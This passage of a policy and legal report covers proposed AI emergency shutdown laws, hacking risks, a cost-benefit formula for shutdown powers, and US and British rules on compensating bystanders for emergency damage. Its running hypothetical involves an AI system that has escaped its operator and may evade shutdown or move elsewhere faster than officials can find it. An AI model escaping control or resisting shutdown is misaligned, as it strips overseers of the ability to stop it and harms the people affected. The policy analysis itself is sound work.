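He says that none of this would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. That is true of the votes and the expiry date, but an independent finding could take far too long. METR's reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices to understand an incident that was already over. The requirement would work better as a check after the order is issued. Experts would have two or three days to confirm the danger, and the order would end automatically if they did not.

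Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raise a similar worry about the kill-switch proposals, arguing that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who makes the decision, what it shuts off and when it is justified. This is a fair description of the bills taken together but less so of each one alone, since the AI Kill Switch Act names the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for deaths and damage. The more serious gap is what the orders shut off, because the bills mostly target the developer, which may have lost control of the system. Klaassen and Frazier also cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development to pause. Under that much pressure, Congress might pass a badly drafted law soon after the next incident, which is the danger Ackerman described.

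### Would a shutdown power work, and could attackers use it?

In Reason, Adam Thierer says the government is very unlikely to be able to use a law like the AI Kill Switch Act to stop an incident immediately. He expects officials to misuse it instead. He also predicts that companies will do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety, and that American developers will fall behind foreign ones that the law does not cover.

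His point about the legal minimum is plausible for routine safety rules but less convincing for shutdown equipment, because customers rarely choose a product for how quickly somebody else can turn it off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building their own emergency brakes, but researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. The objection about foreign competition resembles the one Hale reported from Britain and has the same weakness, since a power over machines in America also covers foreign models that run on them.

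Thierer's constitutional worry deserves more attention because AI systems produce text and carry people's messages, so a president who can shut them down can also silence critics. According to Reason, similar fears helped defeat a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch". A shutdown law can reduce this danger with a narrow trigger and a quick hearing before a judge, but it cannot remove the danger entirely. Neither can improvisation, as the June order demonstrated.

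Another objection is that a compulsory switch creates a new target. Critics of the 2010 proposal also said it would create a single point of failure, and the Washington Examiner article claims that a switch would put critical infrastructure at risk. The danger is clearest in a proposal, described by Slashdot, for chips that would work only with a licence that a regulator periodically renews. The researchers who proposed it warned that criminals could attack such a mechanism. Someone who broke into it could turn off thousands of hospitals' and banks' computers at once.

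The risk of a hacker triggering a shutdown depends on how the switch works. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so breaking into a government computer would not be enough to cause a shutdown. Someone could still forge an order, so the staff would need a reliable way to verify it. For remote controls that act directly on machines, lawmakers could require several people to approve each use. Slashdot compares this with the locks on nuclear weapons. It is safest not to build remote controls where a phone call to a trained engineer would do.

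A legal power may also save less time than its supporters hope. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system fast enough today. A California governor's lawyers might disagree, because that state's emergency law is broad. But the paper's practical objection applies whatever the law is. Data centres have backup power on site, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. An order to the electricity company could therefore fail where an order to the data centre's operator would succeed.

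Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. They also admit that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it.

### A simple calculation

The main trade-off fits into one line. Powers written in advance are better than improvisation when

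q × h × t > n × C

where q is the number of real emergencies a year, h is the harm done by each hour of delay, and t is the number of hours the advance power saves. On the other side, n is the number of extra needless shutdowns a year that happen because the power exists, and C is the average cost of one.

Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years, so q is 0.1, and each hour of delay costs $50 million. Officials who improvise need 24 hours and officials with a ready power need two, so t is 22. The gain is 0.1 × $50 million × 22, or $110 million a year. The power is clearly worth having if it leads to one extra needless shutdown a year at a cost of $20 million, the loss in the data-centre case, but not if that shutdown costs $200 million. All these numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them.

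| Invented case | Yearly gain | Yearly cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needless shutdown costs $20 million | $110 million | $20 million | Yes |
| A needless shutdown costs $200 million | $110 million | $200 million | No |
| Needless shutdowns cost $20 million, but only one real shutdown in ten works | $11 million | $20 million | No |
| Needless shutdowns cost $200 million, but a two-hour check prevents three in four of them | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |

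The last two rows matter most for drafting a law. Even a moderate number of mistakes outweighs the benefit of a power that usually fails, so lawmakers should care as much about equipment and training as about legal authority. A short check can also be worth the delay. In the example, it costs $10 million a year in delay and saves $150 million in needless shutdowns.

The value of n is the hardest to estimate, and it need not be positive. Officials who lack a proper power still shut things down, as the Commerce Department did in June. If a statute with good safeguards replaced improvised orders of that kind, it could reduce the number of needless shutdowns, and then both sides of the formula would favour the advance power. C is uncertain too. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to have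 a plan. A business with a tested backup would lose much less than one without.

The formula leaves out abuse, such as a president shutting down a critic's company, because the harm to political freedom is hard to value in money. It also leaves out deterrence. Developers might take more care if they knew that officials could stop their models, or they might hide incidents to avoid being stopped. And it adds up losses regardless of who bears them, although officials who never have to pay for a needless shutdown have less reason to avoid one.

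Possible catastrophes also make the comparison harder. If a power fixed in advance removed a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, that alone would be worth $1 billion a year and would outweigh every other figure in the table. But nobody can tell one chance in a thousand from one in a million here, and a big enough imagined disaster can justify any power. The possibility of catastrophe is a good reason to have some workable power but not to drop the safeguards, since mistakenly shutting down an electricity grid could also be a catastrophe.

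### Fix the procedure, leave the measures open

A legislature can fix in advance the parts of the response that are the same every time and let officials choose the measure during the incident. Even ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a campaign page in favour of the idea, describes the switch as mainly a set of procedures and protocols.

Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explain in *AI Kill Switches* why the measures need to stay flexible (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). Each method can be narrow or broad. An engineer can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one internet address or thousands. Closing the account may be enough to stop a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. A statute that prescribed one measure in advance would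 therefore often prescribe the wrong one.

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that before issuing an order, officials should ask where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. These questions would make a good legal checklist. A minister could answer them on one page, which a judge could read the next morning. If nobody can identify the right machines in the data-centre case, the official would have to write that down as the reason for cutting off the whole building, and the tenants would later have a record to challenge.

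Britain's Civil Contingencies Act already follows much of this pattern, though it does not make data-centre operators prepare for a shutdown. In America, a law as open-ended as the British one might also fail in court under the major questions doctrine, which calls for clear wording. Congress would at least have to name the kinds of people who can receive an order, including whoever controls the machines, and the kinds of measures they can be ordered to take, such as isolating equipment or cutting its power.

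Each order should have an expiry date, and perhaps the statute should too. If an order lapses after a few days, officials have to look at the evidence again. An expiry date for the statute would make Congress reconsider a law that may have aged badly, but it is riskier, because an AI power could lapse during a budget dispute, as the Defense Production Act's main powers might, and be missing when officials needed it. A compulsory review every two or three years, with the law continuing unless Congress repeals it, would avoid that risk.

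Drills are the cheapest part of the plan and may be the most useful. An operator that has practised would know which tenants use which machines, how to stop the backup generators and whom to call at the hospital. It might find that it can isolate one floor instead of switching off the whole building. The hospital would learn whether it can still open patient records when the data centre is off, and could fix any problem before an emergency.

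## When must the state pay for harm it does in an emergency?

An American government that harms bystanders while averting a disaster usually owes them nothing unless a statute provides for compensation. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but judges have read that duty narrowly in emergencies, and even more narrowly for lost business. British judges were once more generous, but Parliament overruled them. In the data-centre case, the 1,000 businesses and the hospital would probably bear most or all of their $20 million loss.

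The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation". It binds states and cities as well as federal officials. The simplest example is eminent domain, in which the government acquires land for something like a road and pays the owner its market value. The clause is harder to apply when officials destroy property, or stop its owner from using it, to keep other people safe.

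### Burning houses, oil terminals and cedar trees

The doctrine of public necessity excuses damage to private property done to avert a greater public disaster. The classic American case is the California Supreme Court's *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). As a fire spread through San Francisco on 24 December 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house and store blown up to stop it. The owners sued him for $65,000, arguing that they could have saved more of their goods if he had waited.

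The owners in *Surocco v. Geary* lost, although the fire burned on past the site. Chief Justice Murray held that anyone has a natural right to destroy a house in a fire's path in a real emergency. The building would have burned anyway, and the same necessity applied to the goods inside. Murray acknowledged that this was hard on the owners and hoped that the legislature would arrange compensation.

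The city did not have to pay either. In *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco*, the California Supreme Court had followed New York decisions under which a city pays for such a demolition only if a statute requires it. Under the theory set out in a New Jersey case, *American Print Works v. Lawrence*, the right to destroy a house in a fire "appertains to individuals, not to the State". If an official does only what any neighbour could have done, the government has not used its power to acquire property, so it has taken nothing. This reasoning suits a street fire better than a modern shutdown, which depends on an official order that no neighbour could issue.

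Judges also worried that officials would hesitate if they could be sued. In 1788, a Pennsylvania court cited the example of the Lord Mayor of London, who was said to have let half the city burn in 1666 because he feared claims from the owners of the houses he needed to pull down. That is a good reason to protect the mayor from lawsuits, but the city could still pay the owners.

*Bowditch v. Boston* (1879) shows that a bystander can lose even when a statute provides for compensation. During Boston's great fire of 1872, officials demolished a building that contained a firm's stock and machinery. Massachusetts law provided compensation if certain fire officers had jointly ordered the demolition. The claimant could not prove that they had, so he had to rely on the common law and received nothing. The case concerned state law, but later courts have relied on it when applying the Takings Clause,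 as Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024).

Chief Justice Vinson's opinion in *United States v. Caltex Inc.* (1952) applied the same reasoning to war. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Army demolished oil companies' terminals in Manila to keep the advancing Japanese from using them. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles but not the terminals, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to. The vote was seven to two, according to Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. The dissenters, Justices Douglas and Black, thought the public should bear the loss when the government uses up one person's property for the common good.

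In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court did not require full compensation even though there was no emergency. Red cedars in Virginia carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined nearby apple trees, so the state ordered owners to cut down infected cedars near orchards. The owners in the case kept the timber and received $100 for the cost of felling, but nothing for the value of the standing trees. The Court reasoned that the state had to let one kind of property suffer and could choose to save the apple trees because they mattered more to the public.

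A government lawyer could compare a server that hosts an escaped AI system to an infected cedar, since both endanger their neighbours through no fault of the owner. The comparison is much weaker for other tenants' servers in the same building, which host nothing dangerous.

### When a private party saves its own property

The rule is different for private necessity, where someone damages another person's property to protect their own. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The state's highest court agreed that the crew had acted sensibly, but it made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately protected the ship in a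 way that damaged the dock.

This result separates the question of whether someone was right to do the damage from the question of who should pay for it, which the public-necessity cases tend to merge. The shipowner gained from the decision and had to pay for the damage, but the public usually does not pay when it gains from the demolition of a house. If a data-centre operator unplugged a tenant's machines on its own initiative to save its own equipment, the tenant could cite *Vincent*. The tenant probably could not do so if the operator acted on a governor's orders to protect the public. The contract between operator and tenant might settle the matter before a court considered either doctrine.

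### Damage by the police

Most recent American cases on emergency damage concern police who wreck an innocent person's property while chasing a suspect. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), an armed man suspected of shoplifting hid in a family's house near Denver. Officers used explosives and an armoured vehicle in a 19-hour siege that left the house beyond repair. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the family had no takings claim because the officers had used the state's police power to protect health and safety, not eminent domain.

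The Volokh Conspiracy's *South Dakota Supreme Court Rules Property Owners not Entitled to Compensation* (2021), a post on a law professors' blog, calls this distinction a false dichotomy. Courts often find a taking when the government never tried to use eminent domain, and they have done so for regulations meant to protect health or safety. The criticism is convincing because the distinction depends on which power the officials used, while the owner's loss and the public's gain are the same either way.

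The best-known dispute began in July 2020, when an armed kidnapper hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He released the girl he had taken but told police that he planned to shoot it out with them. They fired dozens of tear-gas grenades into the house, blew open doors and flattened a fence, then found that he had killed himself. Everyone agreed that the police had acted properly. The damage came to about $50,000. Baker's insurer refused to pay because her policy excluded damage caused by the government, which Sotomayor describes as typical of property insurance.

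A jury awarded Baker nearly $60,000, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in 2023. The court held that the government owes nothing if the damage was "objectively necessary" in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people, but it refused to exempt all police action from the Takings Clause.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in November 2024. Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote a separate statement because she thought the question was serious. She wrote that the city would certainly have had to pay if it had flattened the house to build a park. She accepted that the older cases may create an exception for property that was bound to be lost anyway, such as a house in the path of a fire or an oil terminal about to fall to an enemy. The damage to Baker's house was necessary, but the house was not bound to be lost anyway, and the Court has never decided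 whether the exception covers such a case.

The tenants' losses in the data-centre case are closer to Baker's than to those in *Surocco*. The escaped system had not touched their files, so their businesses would have kept running if officials had left the power on. A court that limited the exception to inevitable losses could not apply it to the tenants, though they would still have to show that the government took their property.

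Two more cases failed in federal court in late 2025. Police in South Bend, Indiana, wrongly traced a fugitive's internet connection to Amy Hadley's house, fired tear gas into it and ransacked it, causing about $16,000 in damage. In Los Angeles, a fugitive threw Carlos Pena out of his print shop and barricaded himself inside, and police filled the shop with gas. Reason's *Police Destroyed Innocent People's Property—and Left Them With the Bill* (2026) reports that Pena sued for over $60,000 and had to keep working from a garage with a single printer.

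In a case where police had searched the wrong house, the Seventh Circuit held that the Takings Clause never covers damage police do while executing a lawful search warrant. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the Ninth Circuit instead exempted destruction that is reasonable and necessary for public safety. One judge would have rejected Pena's claim on the narrower ground that everyone owns property subject to officers' right to search it and make arrests. That ground would not help a government defend a blackout, which is neither a search nor an arrest.

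The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 19 October shows that the Court declined to hear either appeal. A refusal to hear a case does not decide who was right, although WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026), a local radio report, treated this one as agreement with the lower court. Hadley's lawyers say her claim will continue in state court under Indiana's constitution.

On the same day, Sotomayor and Gorsuch commented on a case about cars that Chicago had impounded over unpaid parking tickets. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit*, Sotomayor urged lower courts to define any police-power exemption "carefully and narrowly" and explain where it comes from. But she agreed that the Court should wait, and four justices must vote to hear a case.

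Property owners have done better under some state constitutions. After losing her federal claim, Baker sought the same money under the Texas constitution, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the award in *Baker v. City of McKinney* on 22 May 2026. *Uno Reverse! CA5 Approves State Takings Remedy After Fifth Amendment Failed* (2026), on the law blog Inverse Condemnation, explains that the two constitutions set different standards, and that Texas may have to pay even for property destroyed during an arrest. In September 2026, Georgia's highest court held that the state is not immune just because it was validly using its police power, according to Inverse Condemnation's *SWAT takings*. South Dakota's highest court ruled the other way in 2021, although that state's constitution promises payment for property "damaged" as well as taken.

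| Court | Must the government pay an innocent owner for damage done under the police power? |
|---|---|
| Seventh, Tenth and Federal Circuits | No, because the police power is separate from eminent domain |
| Fifth and Ninth Circuits | Not if the damage was necessary to protect people |
| Sixth Circuit | Not for damage during a lawful arrest, unless the owner can show precedent for payment |
| Fourth Circuit | Possibly, because the police power is not an automatic exemption |
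| Texas and Georgia, under state constitutions | Possibly, depending on the facts |
| South Dakota, under its state constitution | Not for damage during a warrant or a pursuit |

Federal courts are therefore not moving towards payment, though two justices clearly want to revisit the question. Some state courts are slowly moving that way. Reason's *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home* (2026) notes that Baker, now in her eighties, waited almost six years. A small business that needs $15,000 to pay its staff next week cannot wait that long.

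Compensation also depends on which level of government gives the order. A takings claim against the United States for more than $10,000 goes to the Court of Federal Claims and then, on appeal, to the Federal Circuit, which has one of the least generous rules in the table. A claim against a state must usually go to that state's own courts. If a governor orders the power cut, the tenants' claim may depend more on the wording and history of the state's constitution than on federal court decisions about police raids.

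### Why lost business is harder to recover

A shop that is offline for two days loses money, but the government acquires nothing from it. *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) is the main obstacle to the shop's claim. Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from a manufacturer below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the manufacturer's entire output for the year and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia sued for its lost profit.

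In *Omnia*, the Supreme Court agreed that a contract is property, but held that the government had taken only the steel and had merely frustrated the contract. The Constitution does not require payment for the knock-on effects of a lawful measure, so Omnia received nothing, even though it was the steelmaker's direct customer. If the Constitution did require payment, the government might also owe money to Omnia's customers, and then to their customers. That is a serious practical worry, but a legislature could deal with it by limiting who may claim.

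The Court was just as strict with businesses that the government closed directly. In 1942, federal officials ordered gold mines to stop work so that miners would move to metals needed for the war. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court found no taking, because the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), by contrast, the government had taken possession of a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Court required it to cover some of the losses. An order to switch off a data centre looks much more like the order to the gold mines than the seizure of the coal mine.

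Owners can still argue that a restriction is severe enough to be a taking. Courts usually weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. They compare the damage with the value of the whole property over time, which makes short closures hard to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as an automatic taking. A shop closed for 48 hours would have a much weaker claim, even if it lost its busiest weekend of the year.

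Businesses that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic mostly lost their takings claims. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected one in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020) because the governor's closure order was temporary and protected public health. A California appeals court rejected claims from restaurants and gyms in *640 Tenth, LP v. Newsom* (2022).

Landlords had more success against the federal ban on evictions. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit allowed their claim to proceed because the ban had forced them to let non-paying tenants stay on their property. A data-centre owner could use that argument if officials ordered the owner to keep an escaped system running for investigators to study. The argument would not help against an order to switch the machines off.

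### Suing for negligence

Bystanders might instead argue that officials were careless, for example by cutting the power without checking whether a hospital used the building. The first difficulty is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the United States for an employee's negligence if a private person would be liable under local law.

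The act's discretionary-function exception bars claims over decisions that involve judgment and rest on policy considerations, even if officials abused their discretion. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court used the exception to reject claims over an explosion of government-produced fertiliser that had killed more than 500 people in Texas City, because officials had decided how to make, pack and ship the fertiliser as part of a plan. The decision to black out a data centre is almost certainly discretionary too, because officials must weigh one group's safety against another's losses.

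The exception does not apply when officials ignore a specific instruction. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without first receiving legally required test data. The Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to skip a compulsory step.

The wording of a shutdown law therefore affects whether an injured patient can win compensation. If the statute requires officials to "consider" the effects on hospitals, the patient will probably lose. If it requires them to telephone every hospital that uses the building before cutting the power, and they forget, the patient has a much better case. The patient would still have to show that a private person would be liable for the same mistake under state law, and that the missing call caused the injury.

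State officials have their own protections. California's Emergency Services Act, for example, shields the state from claims over discretionary decisions made under it.

### Burmah Oil and the War Damage Act

A British case with almost the same facts as *Caltex* had the opposite result. In March 1942, British forces in Rangoon destroyed oil installations belonging to the Burmah Oil group to stop the Japanese from capturing them. The company sued, and in *Burmah Oil Co. v Lord Advocate* (1964) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two that the government had to pay.

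The judges accepted that the destruction was lawful under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without an Act of Parliament. But the majority held that the Crown could not use those powers to make one subject bear a cost incurred for everyone's benefit. They made an exception for damage done in battle, which did not cover a planned demolition before the enemy arrived.

The company never collected, because Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. The act also applied to past events. Its supporters argued that the oil company should not do better than the many people who had accepted limited payments for their wartime losses. Congress could not cancel a Takings Clause claim this way, because an ordinary statute cannot override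 the Constitution.

The 1965 act covers only war, so the principle in *Burmah Oil* may still apply in a peacetime emergency. But the principle would seldom help the tenants of a British data centre, because ministers would almost certainly act under a statute such as the Civil Contingencies Act, and the right to payment would then depend mainly on that statute and on human rights law. The case also concerned destroyed property, so it gives little support to a claim by a shop that has only lost sales.

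### Should the public pay?

In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court gave the standard argument for compensation. It wrote that the Takings Clause is meant to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should bear. If the government paid compensation, the $20 million loss in the data-centre case would cost each of America's roughly 130 million households about 15 cents. Without compensation, each small business loses $15,000 only because the escaped system was in its building.

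Governments often respond to compensation claims by saying that they acted lawfully and for good reasons. The City of Los Angeles' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) in Pena's case argues that reasonable law enforcement is a duty of government and does not take property "for public use". Pena's lawyers had argued against this reasoning in their petition two months earlier. According to Reason's *Innocent Property Owners Deserve 'Just Compensation' When Cops Wreck Their Homes* (2026), they said that the Takings Clause assumes the government has a good reason. Payment is not a punishment, and a city that builds a badly needed hospital still has to buy the land. The lawyers are right, but a court must still decide which losses count as a taking.

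A better argument against payment is that everyone gains from the rule over time. Someone whose house is demolished to stop a fire has lived for years in a city where the authorities could stop fires quickly. The law professor Frank Michelman developed a version of this argument in 1967. In his view, refusing compensation is fair if the person who lost out could see that consistently refusing it leaves people like them better off in the long run than consistently paying it. Handling claims costs money, which comes from taxpayers, including the claimants.

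Suppose a business has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $15,000 in an emergency shutdown. Its expected loss is $15 a year. If the government compensated everybody in full, businesses as a group might pay about as much in extra taxes as they received in compensation, plus the cost of processing claims, so on average they would be slightly better off without compensation.

But most businesses will never lose anything, while an unlucky one loses $15,000 at once and may close. People normally insure against such risks, but Baker's experience suggests that ordinary property insurance may not pay when the government causes the damage. A firm that rents space in a large shared data centre is also far more exposed than one that keeps a computer in its back office, even though both are safer once the escaped system is gone. Michelman's test therefore supports leaving small, widely shared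 losses, such as an afternoon without a website, uncompensated, but it is a weak argument for letting a few businesses fail.

Full payment also has a drawback, because a business that expects to recover all its losses has less reason to keep a backup. This justifies paying somewhat less than the full loss, but not refusing to pay at all, because a business cannot protect itself completely against an order it cannot predict.

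### Four people with different claims

Suppose officials in the data-centre case also destroy $2 million of servers that belong to the building's landlord. The landlord has the best claim of anyone, because the government has physically destroyed the landlord's property. If federal officials gave the order, however, the landlord would face the rule that the Federal Circuit applied in *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), when it refused to compensate an innocent drug wholesaler whose goods prosecutors had kept as evidence until they expired. If a city gave the order, courts that use the necessity test would ask whether officials had to destroy the servers. If unplugging them would have been enough, as it often would, the exception should not apply. In California, the state must pay the reasonable value of property it commandeers, so the landlord could also argue that the governor had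 commandeered the servers.

A small business that is offline for 48 hours will almost certainly get no compensation under the Constitution. The government has not occupied or used its property, and two days is too short to count as a taking under the pandemic rulings. If the sudden power cut destroyed the business's own data, it could try to claim for destroyed property, but it would have to prove that the power cut caused the loss, and the public-necessity cases would count against it. Even if that claim succeeded, the business would not recover its $15,000 in lost sales.

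The hospital patient may suffer the worst harm of the four, but the Takings Clause protects property, not health. A patient who receives the wrong medicine because the records are offline would have to prove negligence. The discretionary-function exception would probably defeat a claim against the federal government unless officials had skipped a step they were required to take, and California's emergency law would give the state similar protection. The patient's most realistic claim is against the hospital, for failing to keep a usable backup of its records. If the hospital had a reasonable backup plan and its staff followed it carefully, the patient might receive no compensation.

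A customer of a model that the government has shut down is in almost the same position as Omnia. The customer has a contract with the developer, and the order stops the developer from performing it. Legion LegalTech would have faced this problem if it had sought compensation for losing Fable 5. Even if the government took over the developer's computers and ran the model for its own purposes, it would probably owe payment only to the developer, just as it owed Omnia nothing when it took the manufacturer's steel. Any refund to the customer would depend on the developer's terms of service.

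## How do existing compensation schemes for bystanders work?

Courts seldom make governments pay for emergency losses, but legislatures have sometimes chosen to compensate people for them. Farmers receive money for healthy animals that officials kill to stop a disease. The United States has schemes for people harmed by vaccines, nuclear accidents and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and British police forces pay for riot damage. A few of these schemes paid most claimants quickly, while one has rejected about 98 per cent of the claims it has decided.

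Some compensation schemes pay for harm from the hazard itself, such as when rioters burn down a shop. Others pay for losses caused by the response, such as when government vets slaughter a healthy herd. The tenants in the data-centre case have only losses caused by the response.

### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. When British vets confirmed an outbreak on 20 February 2001, the virus had already reached at least 57 farms. By the end of September, officials had slaughtered more than six million animals, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). They killed over four million to control the disease and the other two million for welfare reasons, mostly because a ban on moving livestock had stranded them.

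Under the Animal Health Act 1981, the government owed owners the value of an infected animal just before it caught the disease, and the value of a healthy animal just before slaughter. Owners did not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and the act set no overall limit on compensation. Taxpayers paid, and the European Union refunded part of the cost.

The government's power to kill healthy animals was less clear. From late March, officials tried to slaughter livestock on farms next to an infected one within 48 hours, a policy known as the contiguous cull. The 1981 act covered animals that were infected or suspected of infection, had been in contact with infected animals, or appeared to the minister to have been exposed. Officials treated a shared boundary as exposure. Some farmers refused to cooperate. The law academics David Campbell and Robert Lee later argued that the policy was unlawful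 because the minister had to consider whether the particular animals had been exposed. That seems a natural reading of the act, since a hill or a wide river might separate neighbouring herds. Parliament removed the doubt in the Animal Health Act 2002, which lets ministers slaughter any animals they think should be killed to stop the disease spreading, even if the animals have not been exposed.

Compensation did not settle this dispute, because farmers were entitled to payment either way. Some wanted to keep flocks their families had bred for generations.

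The amounts caused more trouble. Professional valuers assessed each herd, and they raised their figures as the slaughter went on because they expected replacement animals to become expensive. On 22 March the government introduced standard rates to keep arguments over value from delaying the killing. But farmers could still ask for an individual valuation, as a minister confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, *Foot and Mouth*, 2002). Farmers took the standard rate if their animals were worth less, and called a valuer if they hoped for more. The National Audit Office found that the rates acted as a floor and helped push up the total. It also found that the rates for stranded animals were extremely attractive to farmers.

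Compensation and other payments to farmers came to nearly £1.4 billion. The Independent's *Farm disease errors could cost UK £600m* reported that 59 farmers received more than £1 million each and that one ram brought its owner £50,000. Such large payments made the scheme look careless, though they don't prove overvaluation, since a big pedigree herd is worth a lot. The European Commission later agreed to refund only a third of the compensation instead of the usual 60 per cent, according to *Defra told to act over Foot & Mouth*. The National Audit Office's *Foot and Mouth Disease* noted that in 2005 the government still had not finished designing a new compensation system.

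Tourism lost more than farming. Local authorities closed footpaths across the countryside, and television showed burning piles of carcasses. Tourist businesses and their suppliers lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion in revenue. Some received tax relief or small grants, but they had no right to compensation because officials had not taken or destroyed their property. The revenue figure overstates the national loss because visitors who avoided the Lake District spent much of their money elsewhere, though this did not help the hotels they would have stayed in. The Treasury put the net cost to the economy at less than £2 billion.

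### Bird flu and the duty to take precautions

The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry owners when it orders them to destroy a flock because of avian flu. Its animal health service, APHIS, pays the market value of the birds and eggs destroyed but nothing for birds that have already died of the virus. The virus can kill most of a chicken flock within days, so a farmer who reports an outbreak late loses money. The scheme does not cover income lost while the barns are empty. It has cost taxpayers well over $1 billion since the current outbreak began in 2022.

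American poultry companies often own the birds and pay contract farmers to raise them, so a farmer can lose months of income when birds they don't own are destroyed. APHIS's *Conditions for Payment of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Indemnity Claims* (2018) confirmed a formula that splits each payment between the owner and the farmer. The formula doesn't raise the total, so the farmer's share comes out of the owner's. A similar rule would have helped Omnia, the steel buyer that got nothing when the government requisitioned its supplier's output.

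The main criticism has been that the government kept paying for farms that became infected again. Larger producers already needed a written biosecurity plan, which sets out how they keep the virus away from their birds. APHIS's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) also requires a commercial farm that has had the virus to pass a biosecurity audit before it restocks. A farm that does not pass cannot receive money for a later outbreak, but a farmer whose flock is already infected does not have to wait for an audit to be paid for that flock.

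### Nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. The act limits what the industry can owe and ensures money is available up to that limit. It covers people and businesses outside the plant for injury, property damage and, depending on state law, lost income. Congress has extended it until the end of 2065.

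Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each large nuclear reactor has had to carry $500 million of private insurance since January 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, even if they were not involved. The insurance and shared payments together come to about $16.1 billion per incident, according to the American Nuclear Society. Above that, victims would depend on Congress, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

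Operators pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor into the shared layer. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that this comes to about $2.3 billion a year for 95 reactors, so collecting the whole layer would take nearly seven years. The yearly limit protects operators from a sudden bill but could delay payments to victims. Critics call the overall limit a subsidy, because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Compensation for Japan's 2011 Fukushima accident has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit.

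The largest set of claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, and many others left too. Insurers immediately advanced money to evacuated families for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. These were largely response losses, which families incurred because officials told them to leave or because they feared what might happen next. The act now expressly covers liability from a precautionary evacuation that officials order, even if no accident follows.

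Other claims took far longer. The insurers settled a class action over local economic losses within a few years. About 2,000 people also claimed that radiation from the accident had made them ill. They had to prove this, and the courts dismissed their claims because the scientific evidence was too weak. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, according to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. All of it came from the first layer of insurance, so the shared payments remain untested.

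The act can make claims easier to prove. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up most of their legal defences, including the defence that they were not at fault. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. A declaration would not have helped the people with illnesses much, because they would still have had to prove that the accident made them ill.

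### Two schemes for vaccine injuries

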